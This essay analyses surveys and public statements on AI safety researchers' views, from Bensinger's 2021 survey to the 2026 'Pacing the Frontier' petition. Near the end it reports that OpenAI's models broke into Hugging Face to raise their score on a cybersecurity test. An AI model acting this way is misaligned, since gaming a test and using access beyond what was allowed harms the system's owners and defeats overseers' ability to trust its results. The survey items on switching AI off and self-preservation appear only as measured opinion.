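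Bensinger's survey included a small test of whether people in AI safety understand one another. In 2017, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI, he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so. If the true share had been 80%, a result that low would occur about one time in 40. Opinion may have changed in the four years between the prediction and the survey, but Bensinger accepted that the result cast some doubt on his prediction.

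In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported on a larger survey, in which about 125 alignment researchers gave their views on various claims and then said what they thought the community as a whole believed.

| Subject | What researchers thought | What they expected others to think |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
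| Whether alignment work and work on AI capabilities conflict | Mostly that they are compatible | That they are fundamentally incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before general AI arrives | Fairly hopeful | Much less hopeful |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | Over 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Which research directions are most promising | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same |

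Researchers understood their colleagues' technical tastes well. But they overestimated the community's alarm and its suspicion of work that might make AI more capable, and they thought it expected danger sooner than it did. Bensinger's failed forecast had also overestimated alarm.

One possible cause is that the most worried people write more. In the 2021 survey, respondents who gave high estimates of risk were much more likely to add substantial comments, though Bensinger did not know why. If the same is true on the forums, readers who judge opinion by what they read there will overestimate how worried everyone is, even if nobody hides doubts or punishes dissenters.

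The consequences could still resemble groupthink. A researcher who expects general AI in fifteen years may say nothing if they think everyone else expects it in three. A young researcher may turn down useful work because they wrongly believe colleagues would condemn it as capabilities research. AE Studio found these mistaken beliefs in its survey but did not ask whether people had kept quiet or changed their plans because of them, so the survey does not show whether the beliefs affected anyone's behaviour.

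The mistakes may also partly reflect who took part. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. If the respondents were less alarmed than the whole community, their predictions could have been right about the community and wrong only about the other respondents. AE Studio also had a stake in some of the results, since it wants more support for neglected research directions, and it interpreted the survey as a reason to fund them. That doesn't affect the answers about timelines, but it is a reason to be cautious about AE Studio's broader conclusions.

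Uncertainty about the community's views seems to have lasted. In July 2026, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) ran a second round of community polls. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) explained in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* that many people they had spoken to had very different intuitions about where the community stood. They planned to compare the views of ordinary voters with those of a panel of researchers. This comparison could show whether the two groups differ, but not whether either understands the other.

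### Similar people, different opinions

AE Studio's respondents had much in common. Men outnumbered women almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and about 55% identified as politically progressive to some extent. Only four called themselves conservatives. About 60% had been in the field for less than two years, so many had joined as it was growing.

These newcomers had not made the field diverse in age, sex or politics, at least among readers of the forums. Janis listed similar backgrounds as one of the structural faults behind groupthink. In written comments, some respondents described a small, insular community where a few thought leaders had too much influence. AE Studio used a language model to summarise those comments, so it is hard to tell how many people made this complaint.

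Opinions still varied on many questions. Women were somewhat more likely than men to want other disciplines involved, and less likely to think that alignment researchers needed a technical background. There were so few women that these differences had little effect on the overall results. Recruiting different people might therefore change what the field thinks, which would fit the mixing answer.

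### How far safety researchers differ from other AI experts

Safety researchers may see their views as varied even if outsiders see them as uniform. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with academics and engineers by asking 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

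| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

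Field interprets the answers as reflecting two worldviews, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who held the first tended to think the risks were overstated and to want general AI sooner. They were also less familiar with concepts from safety research. Field suggests that this unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism. But their scepticism could also have caused the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it.

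Field gives only an overall standard deviation for each statement, not one for each group, so the formula cannot be applied directly. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that just seven of them answered. If so, they were almost unanimous in disagreeing with the statement about turning AI off. Their average of 1.29 means that their answers added up to nine, so at least five of the seven chose 1, the strongest disagreement, and nobody went above 3.

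Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the same fellowship, Cambridge's ERA programme. If safety researchers copy each other's views, we would expect people who shared a training programme to agree, as these seven did that AI might be impossible to switch off. But they may have applied to the programme because they already thought so, and seven people cannot represent a field of more than a thousand. The 10% response rate is another weakness, because people with strong views about AI risk may have been keener to reply.

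Much larger surveys confirm that the field is unusual. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Misuse, misinformation and jobs came up more often. Respondents were asked only for their greatest worry, so the other 97% may still have thought extinction possible. In another survey, cited by *Big Picture AI Safety*, the median estimate among some 2,700 machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results.

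Selection alone could produce this gap between the field and other AI researchers, so the gap does not show whether either side has groupthink. But it means a survey of only the field will leave out many of the people most likely to dispute the field's premises.

Views may also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than frontier company researchers about an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement at an accelerating pace. Interviewees disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured transparency. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

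Company researchers might expect faster progress because they see unreleased models, because optimists about AI are more likely to join companies, or because colleagues influence one another. The interviews cannot show which of these explanations apply. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and most were not safety specialists. The interviews are weak evidence that employers affect opinions about the speed of progress, and they don't measure how far company safety researchers differ from other camps.

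Professions differ more clearly in how they prefer to do research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, including 32 technical researchers and 25 governance researchers. Technical researchers tended to place less value on studies of human subjects, such as interviews and experiments, and to collaborate less across disciplines. But in follow-up interviews, several technical researchers criticised their colleagues' reliance on single numerical scores. The survey had no questions about the probability of catastrophe or the merits of a pause.

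### The leaders' survey of 2026

The most direct recent evidence of the field's views on risk comes from the Summit on Existential Security, the invitation-only meeting that drew complaints about its guest list. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

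The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people put the risk at 70% or more. Some of this spread arose because respondents interpreted the question differently. One respondent gave extinction less than a 10% chance but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and did not assume it would be bad. Others did not count a future in which people deliberately handed power to successors who shared their values.

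Respondents agreed more closely about when general AI would arrive. When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs, half chose a year from 2031 to 2036, and nobody chose one after 2045. People who expected it sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (-0.25). Differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation), so two people with the same timeline could still disagree greatly about the risk.

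Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Opinion was more divided on preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. Those who expected general AI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to this, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research. Advocacy, governance, pressure on companies and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

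The strongest objection to the survey is that it may have recorded an echo chamber, because it polled like-minded people who had been invited and given memos to read. The critic who raised this objection estimated that the invitees represented only about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Respondents agreed most clearly about seizures of power by people, a subject the memos had emphasized.

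An organiser conceded a real effect to watch for but thought the critic had exaggerated it, since many respondents had probably considered these questions long before the summit. The organiser also thought it fair to select people who cared about existential risk for an event on that subject. Another commenter replied that several other circles cared about it too, and listed five. An attendee thought about half of those were decently represented.

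The objection weakens some findings more than others. If the invitation list favoured one circle, agreement on priorities is hard to interpret, because people who disagreed might not have been invited. The memos could also have influenced some attendees. But the wide range of risk estimates is harder to dismiss on these grounds. If the critic is right that most attendees came from a single cluster, that cluster included people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 95%. That much variety within one camp counts against the idea that growth left the field with several uniform circles.

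The survey is a much poorer guide to differences between camps. In the 2021 data, removing five people from MIRI more than halved the total variance. If few people from such a distinctive group attended the summit, the survey could have missed most of the disagreement between camps. The organisers did not publish averages by employer or strategy, so nobody can use the formula to check.

The 24-point spread in 2026 and the 29-point spread in Bensinger's full results come from surveys with different questions and different respondents, so comparing them cannot show that opinion has narrowed. The comparison also doesn't support the mixing answer, that variety increased as the field grew.

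### Polls on a pause and other disputes

More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, though few of them can have been full-time campaigners. This limited evidence does not fit well with the expectation that camps, which are defined by strategy, should divide more sharply over a pause than over estimates of risk. However, the survey statement combined a halt with a slowdown, so people who agreed with it could still disagree about actual policies.

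In a 2025 poll of 39 voters on the Effective Altruism Forum, 13% wanted nobody ever to build general AI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred. Another 31% preferred other regulation. A majority therefore supported a ban or a pause, at least under some conditions, but no single position had a majority. The poll's organiser summarised the results in a reply to Tegmark's post on the field's two camps.

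The poll also covered what individuals might acceptably do. According to *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, the typical voter probably thought it acceptable to do safety work at an AI company, although about a quarter objected to investing in AI. Respondents to a companion poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, leaned towards a global pause now or soon, but also accepted safety jobs at both more and less careful companies.

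Elmore thinks working at these companies is wrong, and some insiders think a pause is unworkable, but many voters evidently saw no contradiction in supporting a pause and accepting such jobs. This favours the labelling answer, in which a person's camp is a poor guide to their other opinions. However, poll respondents don't have to choose a job, and the two views can become hard to combine once someone has an employer.

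CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports its first community polls, which covered more specialised disputes and attracted 1,444 votes across 15 questions. Answers were on an 11-point scale from -5 to +5. Voters disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1, close to the 3.2 that an even spread across all 11 options would give. They agreed much more on whether AI should be compassionate, which 89% favoured, although people could mean very different things by "compassionate".

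CaML also put most of the questions to 14 invited researchers. The panel leaned 1.2 points in favour of prioritising work to prevent astronomical suffering over work on existential risk, while the community leaned against it by the same amount. A commenter pointed out that about half of the panel specialised in animals, digital minds or suffering, a much larger share than in alignment research as a whole. CaML accepted the criticism. The community voters had all answered through a single forum, so neither group represented the field.

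### What no survey has measured

No published survey reports the average and spread of each of the four camps' answers to the same question. Pause campaigners can hardly be identified in the existing data, and no recent survey separates company safety researchers from those at universities and nonprofits in enough detail. The formula can therefore split the variance by employer for 2021, but not by camp for 2026.

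No one has asked the same people, or comparable samples, the same questions before and after the field grew, so an increase in the variety of views could reflect new members, new events or a different questionnaire. A useful survey would also record when people joined and how they trained. If newcomers from outside the usual fellowships held different views from those who came through them, that would support the idea that growth brought in different views. If views didn't vary with when people joined or how they trained, either the field would be selecting people who already agreed or its members would be reaching similar conclusions by different routes.

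Researchers also know little about how well the camps understand one another. AE Studio asked about "the community", which may hide larger mistakes about particular camps. A company researcher might predict other company researchers' views accurately but assume that all campaigners are certain of disaster. Asking each camp to predict the others' answers as well as its own would reveal such mistakes. Surveys would measure groupthink better by asking people whether they had withheld a doubt from colleagues, and what they feared would happen if they spoke, than by asking them to estimate risk.

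A random sample of 30 people would typically be enough to estimate a camp's average to within about five points, if the standard deviation within the camp is about 25 points, as it was among the summit's respondents. Agent foundations is too small for such a sample, with only about eight full-time equivalents on McAleese's list. A survey would have to question nearly everyone in the camp, and colleagues who know one another that well might recognise each other's answers. Anonymity would therefore be hardest to guarantee in agent foundations, where members may also find it most awkward to disagree.

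## What conflict between camps did to shared agreement

No survey compares the camps, but their members have signed or declined to sign several public statements, three of which are especially useful for comparing them. In May 2023, the heads of AI companies and their critics signed the same sentence about human extinction. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but no chief executive of a leading American AI company joined them. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies asked for the means to slow AI development later.

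In between, people in the field argued in public about who was on which side. The three texts contained different requests, and different people could sign them, so the apparent breakdown and partial recovery in relations may partly reflect those differences.

| | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode |
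| What signatories agreed to | Extinction from AI is a global priority | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI development |
| Who could sign | Experts and public figures | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Heads of leading US companies | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed | None signed | Amodei signed; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

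### A sentence without a policy

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it while their companies were building the most capable models. So did the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who later supported a prohibition.

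The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A long list of names was a sensible way to correct a misjudged consensus like the one Schanck described.

The organisers had also avoided an argument over a pause. Two months earlier, many of the same leaders had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the organisers' 22-word sentence was hardly more nuanced, but that it left out the pause.

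The agreement still had some value, because few AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, yet company heads signed a statement that used the word "extinction". But both they and their critics could sign it without changing their minds about a pause.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people's views on AI risk had got worse since 2023, and that it would be interesting to ask the same signatories to reaffirm the sentence. If they refused, that would show the agreement hadn't lasted.

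### A prohibition without the companies

The signatories of an October 2025 statement wanted governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a Future of Life Institute press release (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000.

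Hardly any signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement came from the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in corporate leadership, and nobody at Meta or xAI. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, did sign. American executives often say they cannot stop because China won't. His signature alone does not refute them, but it shows that the head of an AI company could sign.

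Tegmark, the institute's president, says he invited the chief executive of every US frontier AI company to sign and that none did. He also says an employee of a top company told him he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark invited nervous employees to pledge to sign if a certain number of colleagues, perhaps five or ten, did the same. If people were keeping quiet only because they expected to stand alone, an offer like this could persuade them to sign.

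An OpenAI employee replied that they would not sign, but for a different reason. They argued that nobody had agreed on what superintelligence was, or on how work towards it differed from other AI development. They also expected a prohibition to push companies and countries into developing AI in secret. They encouraged colleagues who disagreed to sign, and said that, as far as they knew, nobody at OpenAI had suffered for signing a petition supporting SB 1047.

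Another reader had signed the 2023 sentence and would happily have endorsed the demand for scientific consensus, but objected to making public support a condition. This reader thought people instinctively disliked some very good things, including free speech and free markets, and did not want a poll to settle a critical decision. A signatory could therefore reject the prohibition without contradicting the 2023 sentence.

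The signatories also differed on what the prohibition meant. Tegmark told the press that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence. Russell wrote in the same press release that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark defended the loose wording, saying experts and legislators could settle the definitions once there was political will to act.

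*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, fills in some of the detail. It proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. Someone who signed based on Russell's understanding might well refuse to sign this treaty.

### Choosing sides

Tegmark then used the statement to divide the AI safety community into two camps. In his post asking readers which side they were on, he put people who wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" in Camp A. They typically thought superintelligence was inevitable and preferred that their own company or country build it first. Camp B thought nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction. Tegmark welcomed the new statement partly because it separated two groups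 that the 2023 sentence had brought together.

Several readers agreed that he had found an important disagreement but disliked the way he presented it. One feared that naming the groups would make them more real, and objected to a title that asked people to pick a side instead of examining a belief. Another, who fitted neither group, wanted to try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination failed, and keep relatively responsible developers from stopping alone. Others saw truth in both positions, saying that racing was wrong but stopping would be extremely hard.

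One defender of the post also disliked polarisation, but less than the prospect of "all of my loved ones being killed". They thought Tegmark was breaking up a "conflationary alliance", in which people cooperate under a shared name although they mean incompatible things by it. Those who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and those who want to build it carefully had both worked under the name of AI safety, so a politician who met one of each could reasonably wonder what people in the field were asking for.

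The defender was right that these aims conflict. The objectors worried that people who know someone's answer to one question would then start guessing that person's other answers. Weatherall and O'Connor's second model describes this danger, because in it disagreement about one subject reduces trust on another.

Tegmark himself made such a guess when he wrote that Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding safety standards, like those for medicines. But the OpenAI employee who rejected the prohibition also wanted thoughtful regulation, and Amodei later proposed a binding federal law. Willingness to sign the 2025 statement was a poor guide to whether someone wanted binding rules.

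### Misunderstandings over a book

A month earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would predictably kill everyone, so governments had to stop its development worldwide. Some people in the field embraced this argument. Mowshowitz used the book's title as shorthand for the danger when explaining the 2025 statement, adding that "probably" everyone would die.

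Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was disappointed by the book and thought its arguments were weaker than they should have been. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10%, depending on how takeover was defined. He preferred to try many partial measures at once, both technical and political, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He worried that readers would neglect these measures, or decide that a worldwide ban was impossible and give up.

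MacAskill had met a donor who took the risk of a takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered foolish. MacAskill suspected that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* had given them that impression. Tegmark's defender had complained of the same confusion from the other side. Both wanted outsiders to know that people in AI safety disagree about whether to stop AI development.

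Rob Bensinger, who surveyed the field in 2021 while at MIRI, published a reply to MacAskill's short review. He portrayed MacAskill as broadly content with how things were going and more or less calling on governments to do nothing. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, was astonished, and asked how Bensinger had understood MacAskill's statement in the review that the risk of a takeover was "enormously important".

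Bensinger said the phrase had barely registered. He still partly associated MacAskill with an earlier period when MacAskill seemed unconcerned about near-term catastrophes, and he said the phrase could have been a polite way to describe a one-in-10,000 chance. Shlegeris had asked AI models to compare the review with Bensinger's summary, and they also rated the summary unfair. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, but he still thought the review would mislead most readers and that MacAskill could easily have been clearer.

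Once they had sorted this out, the two sides agreed more than it had seemed. Bensinger listed several points on which MacAskill apparently agreed with MIRI, including that AI companies were irresponsible, that governments should monitor computing power, and that the world might someday need a slowdown. Bensinger said these points mattered far more to MIRI than whether doom was 20% likely or nearly certain. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to center their book on near-certain doom, so a reviewer who rejected that claim was right to focus on it.

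MacAskill also said it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development", very close to what company employees asked for in 2026. But he leaned towards thinking that faster progress at present was mildly good, partly because society would wake up to the danger earlier. One supporter of a pause told him that the partial measures he favoured could not bring the risk below 50%, and that people had to try for a pause even if it seemed unrealistic.

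This is only one exchange, between people who write about these subjects for a living, but it shows how conflict can hide agreement. Bensinger knew the field well and had surveyed it, yet he misjudged a prominent colleague's view on the question that mattered most to him.

### Who signed in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon become automated, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society might then need to buy time, but no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington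 for a way to slow AI* (2026) pointed out.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* puts the number at 1,224 a day later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts it at 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

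Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed the petition by the first evening. He counted the names on its website and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories of the 2025 prohibition | Signatories of the 2026 petition at launch | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 | 3.3% |
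| Google, including DeepMind | 5 | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 0 | 62 | No estimate |

The Google figure is probably too high for Google DeepMind. Trask divided the number of signatories by about 10,000 employees, far fewer than Google's total, but some signatories worked outside DeepMind, including a security chief at Google Cloud. The staff totals also include sales and office jobs, and Mowshowitz noticed that the best-known researchers had signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

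About 70 times as many employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2026 as in 2025. Staff growth cannot explain so large a rise, but the rise does not measure how many people changed their minds. The 2026 request was weaker, and employees could sign it anonymously. Signing also meant agreeing with company strategy, when in 2025 it had meant opposing it. Many employees could see their own leaders' names on the list, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition soon after it appeared. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

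Critics doubted the signatories' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that they "could just stop". This is a fair challenge to Amodei, but an ordinary engineer cannot halt Anthropic. Other critics suspected that the large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, replied that he simply agreed with the text and believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere.

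The petition's greatest limit as evidence is that only company employees could sign it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all the original signatories worked at companies building frontier models. Pause campaigners, governance specialists and independent theorists could not sign, so the list cannot show agreement across the field. This is why Hinton, Bengio and Russell are missing. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2023 sentence as professors at Berkeley, could sign only because they had since taken jobs at Meta and Google.

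Other camps took part in different ways. Governance specialists could not sign the petition, but they helped to organise it. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* names two nonprofits that supported it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, the group that co-sponsored SB 1047.

The petition does not show a consensus inside the companies either. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed, welcomed a "consensus across labs", but Trask estimated that about 96% of staff at the three companies did not sign on the first day. Those staff may have disagreed, had no opinion or not heard about it. On the day the petition appeared, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was full of "doom", though Meta's chief scientist had signed.

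### What the signatories meant

Seventy signatories left public comments at launch, and they had clearly not all agreed to the same thing. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis.

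They also differed over what slowing down would involve. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research and development into safety, not doing less of it. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Lauren Deason of Meta thought the meaning of "pace" needed much more clarity and supported working it out internationally.

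Two signatories quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* were even further apart on the danger. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, stressing that this was a very approximate guess. Dean Ball of OpenAI expected AI to go extraordinarily well if people were even moderately prudent. Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

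The word "pace" was broad enough to include all of them. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to avoiding bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. People who like the car's current speed and people who already find it frightening can both oppose adding the engine.

Outsiders often missed the distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that company staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Senator Bernie Sanders described the request as a call for "a pause button" and demanded that the companies press it immediately.

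Some signatories would have agreed at least partly with Sanders. Jacob Coxon was on the list at launch, and six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic, writing of his two employers that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026).

### Soares's line-by-line critique

Soares, the book's co-author, thought the petition was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft, and went through it clause by clause. The signatories began by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares pointed out that experts were arguing over whether AI had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the shorter commutes.

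He approved of the warning about automated research and the admission that society might need to buy time. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because it presented AI as a good thing that merely needed extra care. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers would think of models that escape from tests and attack other companies, while many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity.

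He thought the promise of better security and oversight would be nearly useless once AI began to improve itself rapidly. He would have written that society might need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Even so, he was glad the petition existed and thanked the people who coordinated it.

Mowshowitz, who endorsed the petition, conceded much of this. He agreed that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and that Soares's sentence was better, but said the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. He defended the references to security and oversight as necessary first steps, which people could later show to be insufficient. He said the petition mentioned existing work on monitoring new models so that the White House would find the request easier to accept.

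Mowshowitz thinks the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. The organisers could have offered an optional, stronger second sentence and published how many people endorsed each sentence. This would have kept everyone on the main list and shown officials how many of the staff agreed with Soares.

His complaint also applies to the 2023 sentence. Vague wording attracts more signatories, but outsiders learn only the weakest view they all share. Readers of the petition could not have guessed that Thomas saw a 40% chance of catastrophe. Coxon's later remark that colleagues choose their public words "to sound sensible" suggests that Thomas was not the only one whose concerns were stronger than the public wording showed.

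### How much the break-in changed

A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said OpenAI had paused some training as a result. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited this and similar incidents when he backed the petition in a press release, *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026).

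The petition's main idea is older than the break-in. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 9 July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development, proposed slowing progress to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The petition does not mention the break-in, and signatories' comments are mostly about the speed of progress and competition between companies.

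The incident probably affected how many people signed, and how quickly, more than what they asked for. David Krueger, who founded the AI nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that a general unease that had several causes had probably moved many signatories. The list gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how many had agreed to sign before OpenAI's disclosure.

The evidence is clearer that events changed individual minds. Mo Bavarian, who had worked for years on making OpenAI's models more capable, used to think it was too early for alignment research to be critical. He came to consider it the most important problem because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics and because the Hugging Face incident made matters more serious. Mowshowitz had thought it premature to force companies to slow down. After the incident, he still did not think a full pause was warranted, but he was "a lot less confident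 about this" than he had been two weeks earlier.

O'Connor and Weatherall's model of mistrust suggests why an incident might produce agreement where argument had failed. Company staff may discount warnings from campaigners, and campaigners may discount reassurances from companies. In this case, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI then admitted responsibility against its own interest, so campaigners and company staff didn't have to trust each other to believe that it had happened.

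People still drew different lessons from it. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Microsoft and other companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. Willison notes that 235 companies signed, including OpenAI, which joined later. A person could support both that letter and the petition, but slowing AI everywhere would be harder if anyone could take a powerful model and develop it further.

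Geoffrey Irving, who had led research at DeepMind, drew the much stronger conclusion that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone stopped. Irving argued that the situation had become too dangerous to fit this description, since a company that continued was putting itself at risk along with everyone else. He also argued that a company that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. The signatories had said that companies felt unable to slow down alone, so Irving was rejecting the premise of their request.

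### Broken, exposed or narrowed

If conflict destroyed a real consensus, people must once have agreed on something they later disputed. The three statements do not fit this pattern well. The leaders who signed in May 2023 had not signed a pause letter that March, so the dispute about stopping already existed. None of the chief executives who ignored the 2025 call for a prohibition had ever promised to support one. Amodei signed in both 2023 and 2026, and the later statement describes more specifically how people might lose control.

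Conflict between camps mainly damaged how well people understood one another. Bensinger mistook a partial ally for an opponent, a donor turned away from the whole field, and at least one employee was too frightened to sign. This harm was real even if there was no earlier agreement about policy to destroy.

Conflict exposed how little the 2023 signatories had agreed on. They believed extinction was a serious possibility but had left open what anyone should do about it. That year's dispute over responsible scaling policies began to reveal their differences, and the proposed prohibition made them obvious. However, the prohibition was a demanding test of agreement. Someone could refuse to sign because they wanted to race, thought the definition was poor, or distrusted public opinion, and Tegmark's division into two camps hid those differences.

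The main evidence that conflict also prepared the way for a narrower agreement is the petition's wording. Its drafters avoided "pause", "ban" and "superintelligence", the words that had caused the most trouble, and asked for preparation instead of a halt. They seem to have learned this from the earlier disputes, but they have not said so, and they had other reasons for caution, such as the need to appeal to a White House that disliked AI regulation. Anthropic's warning in June and the break-in in July may have mattered more than anything the camps had said to one another.

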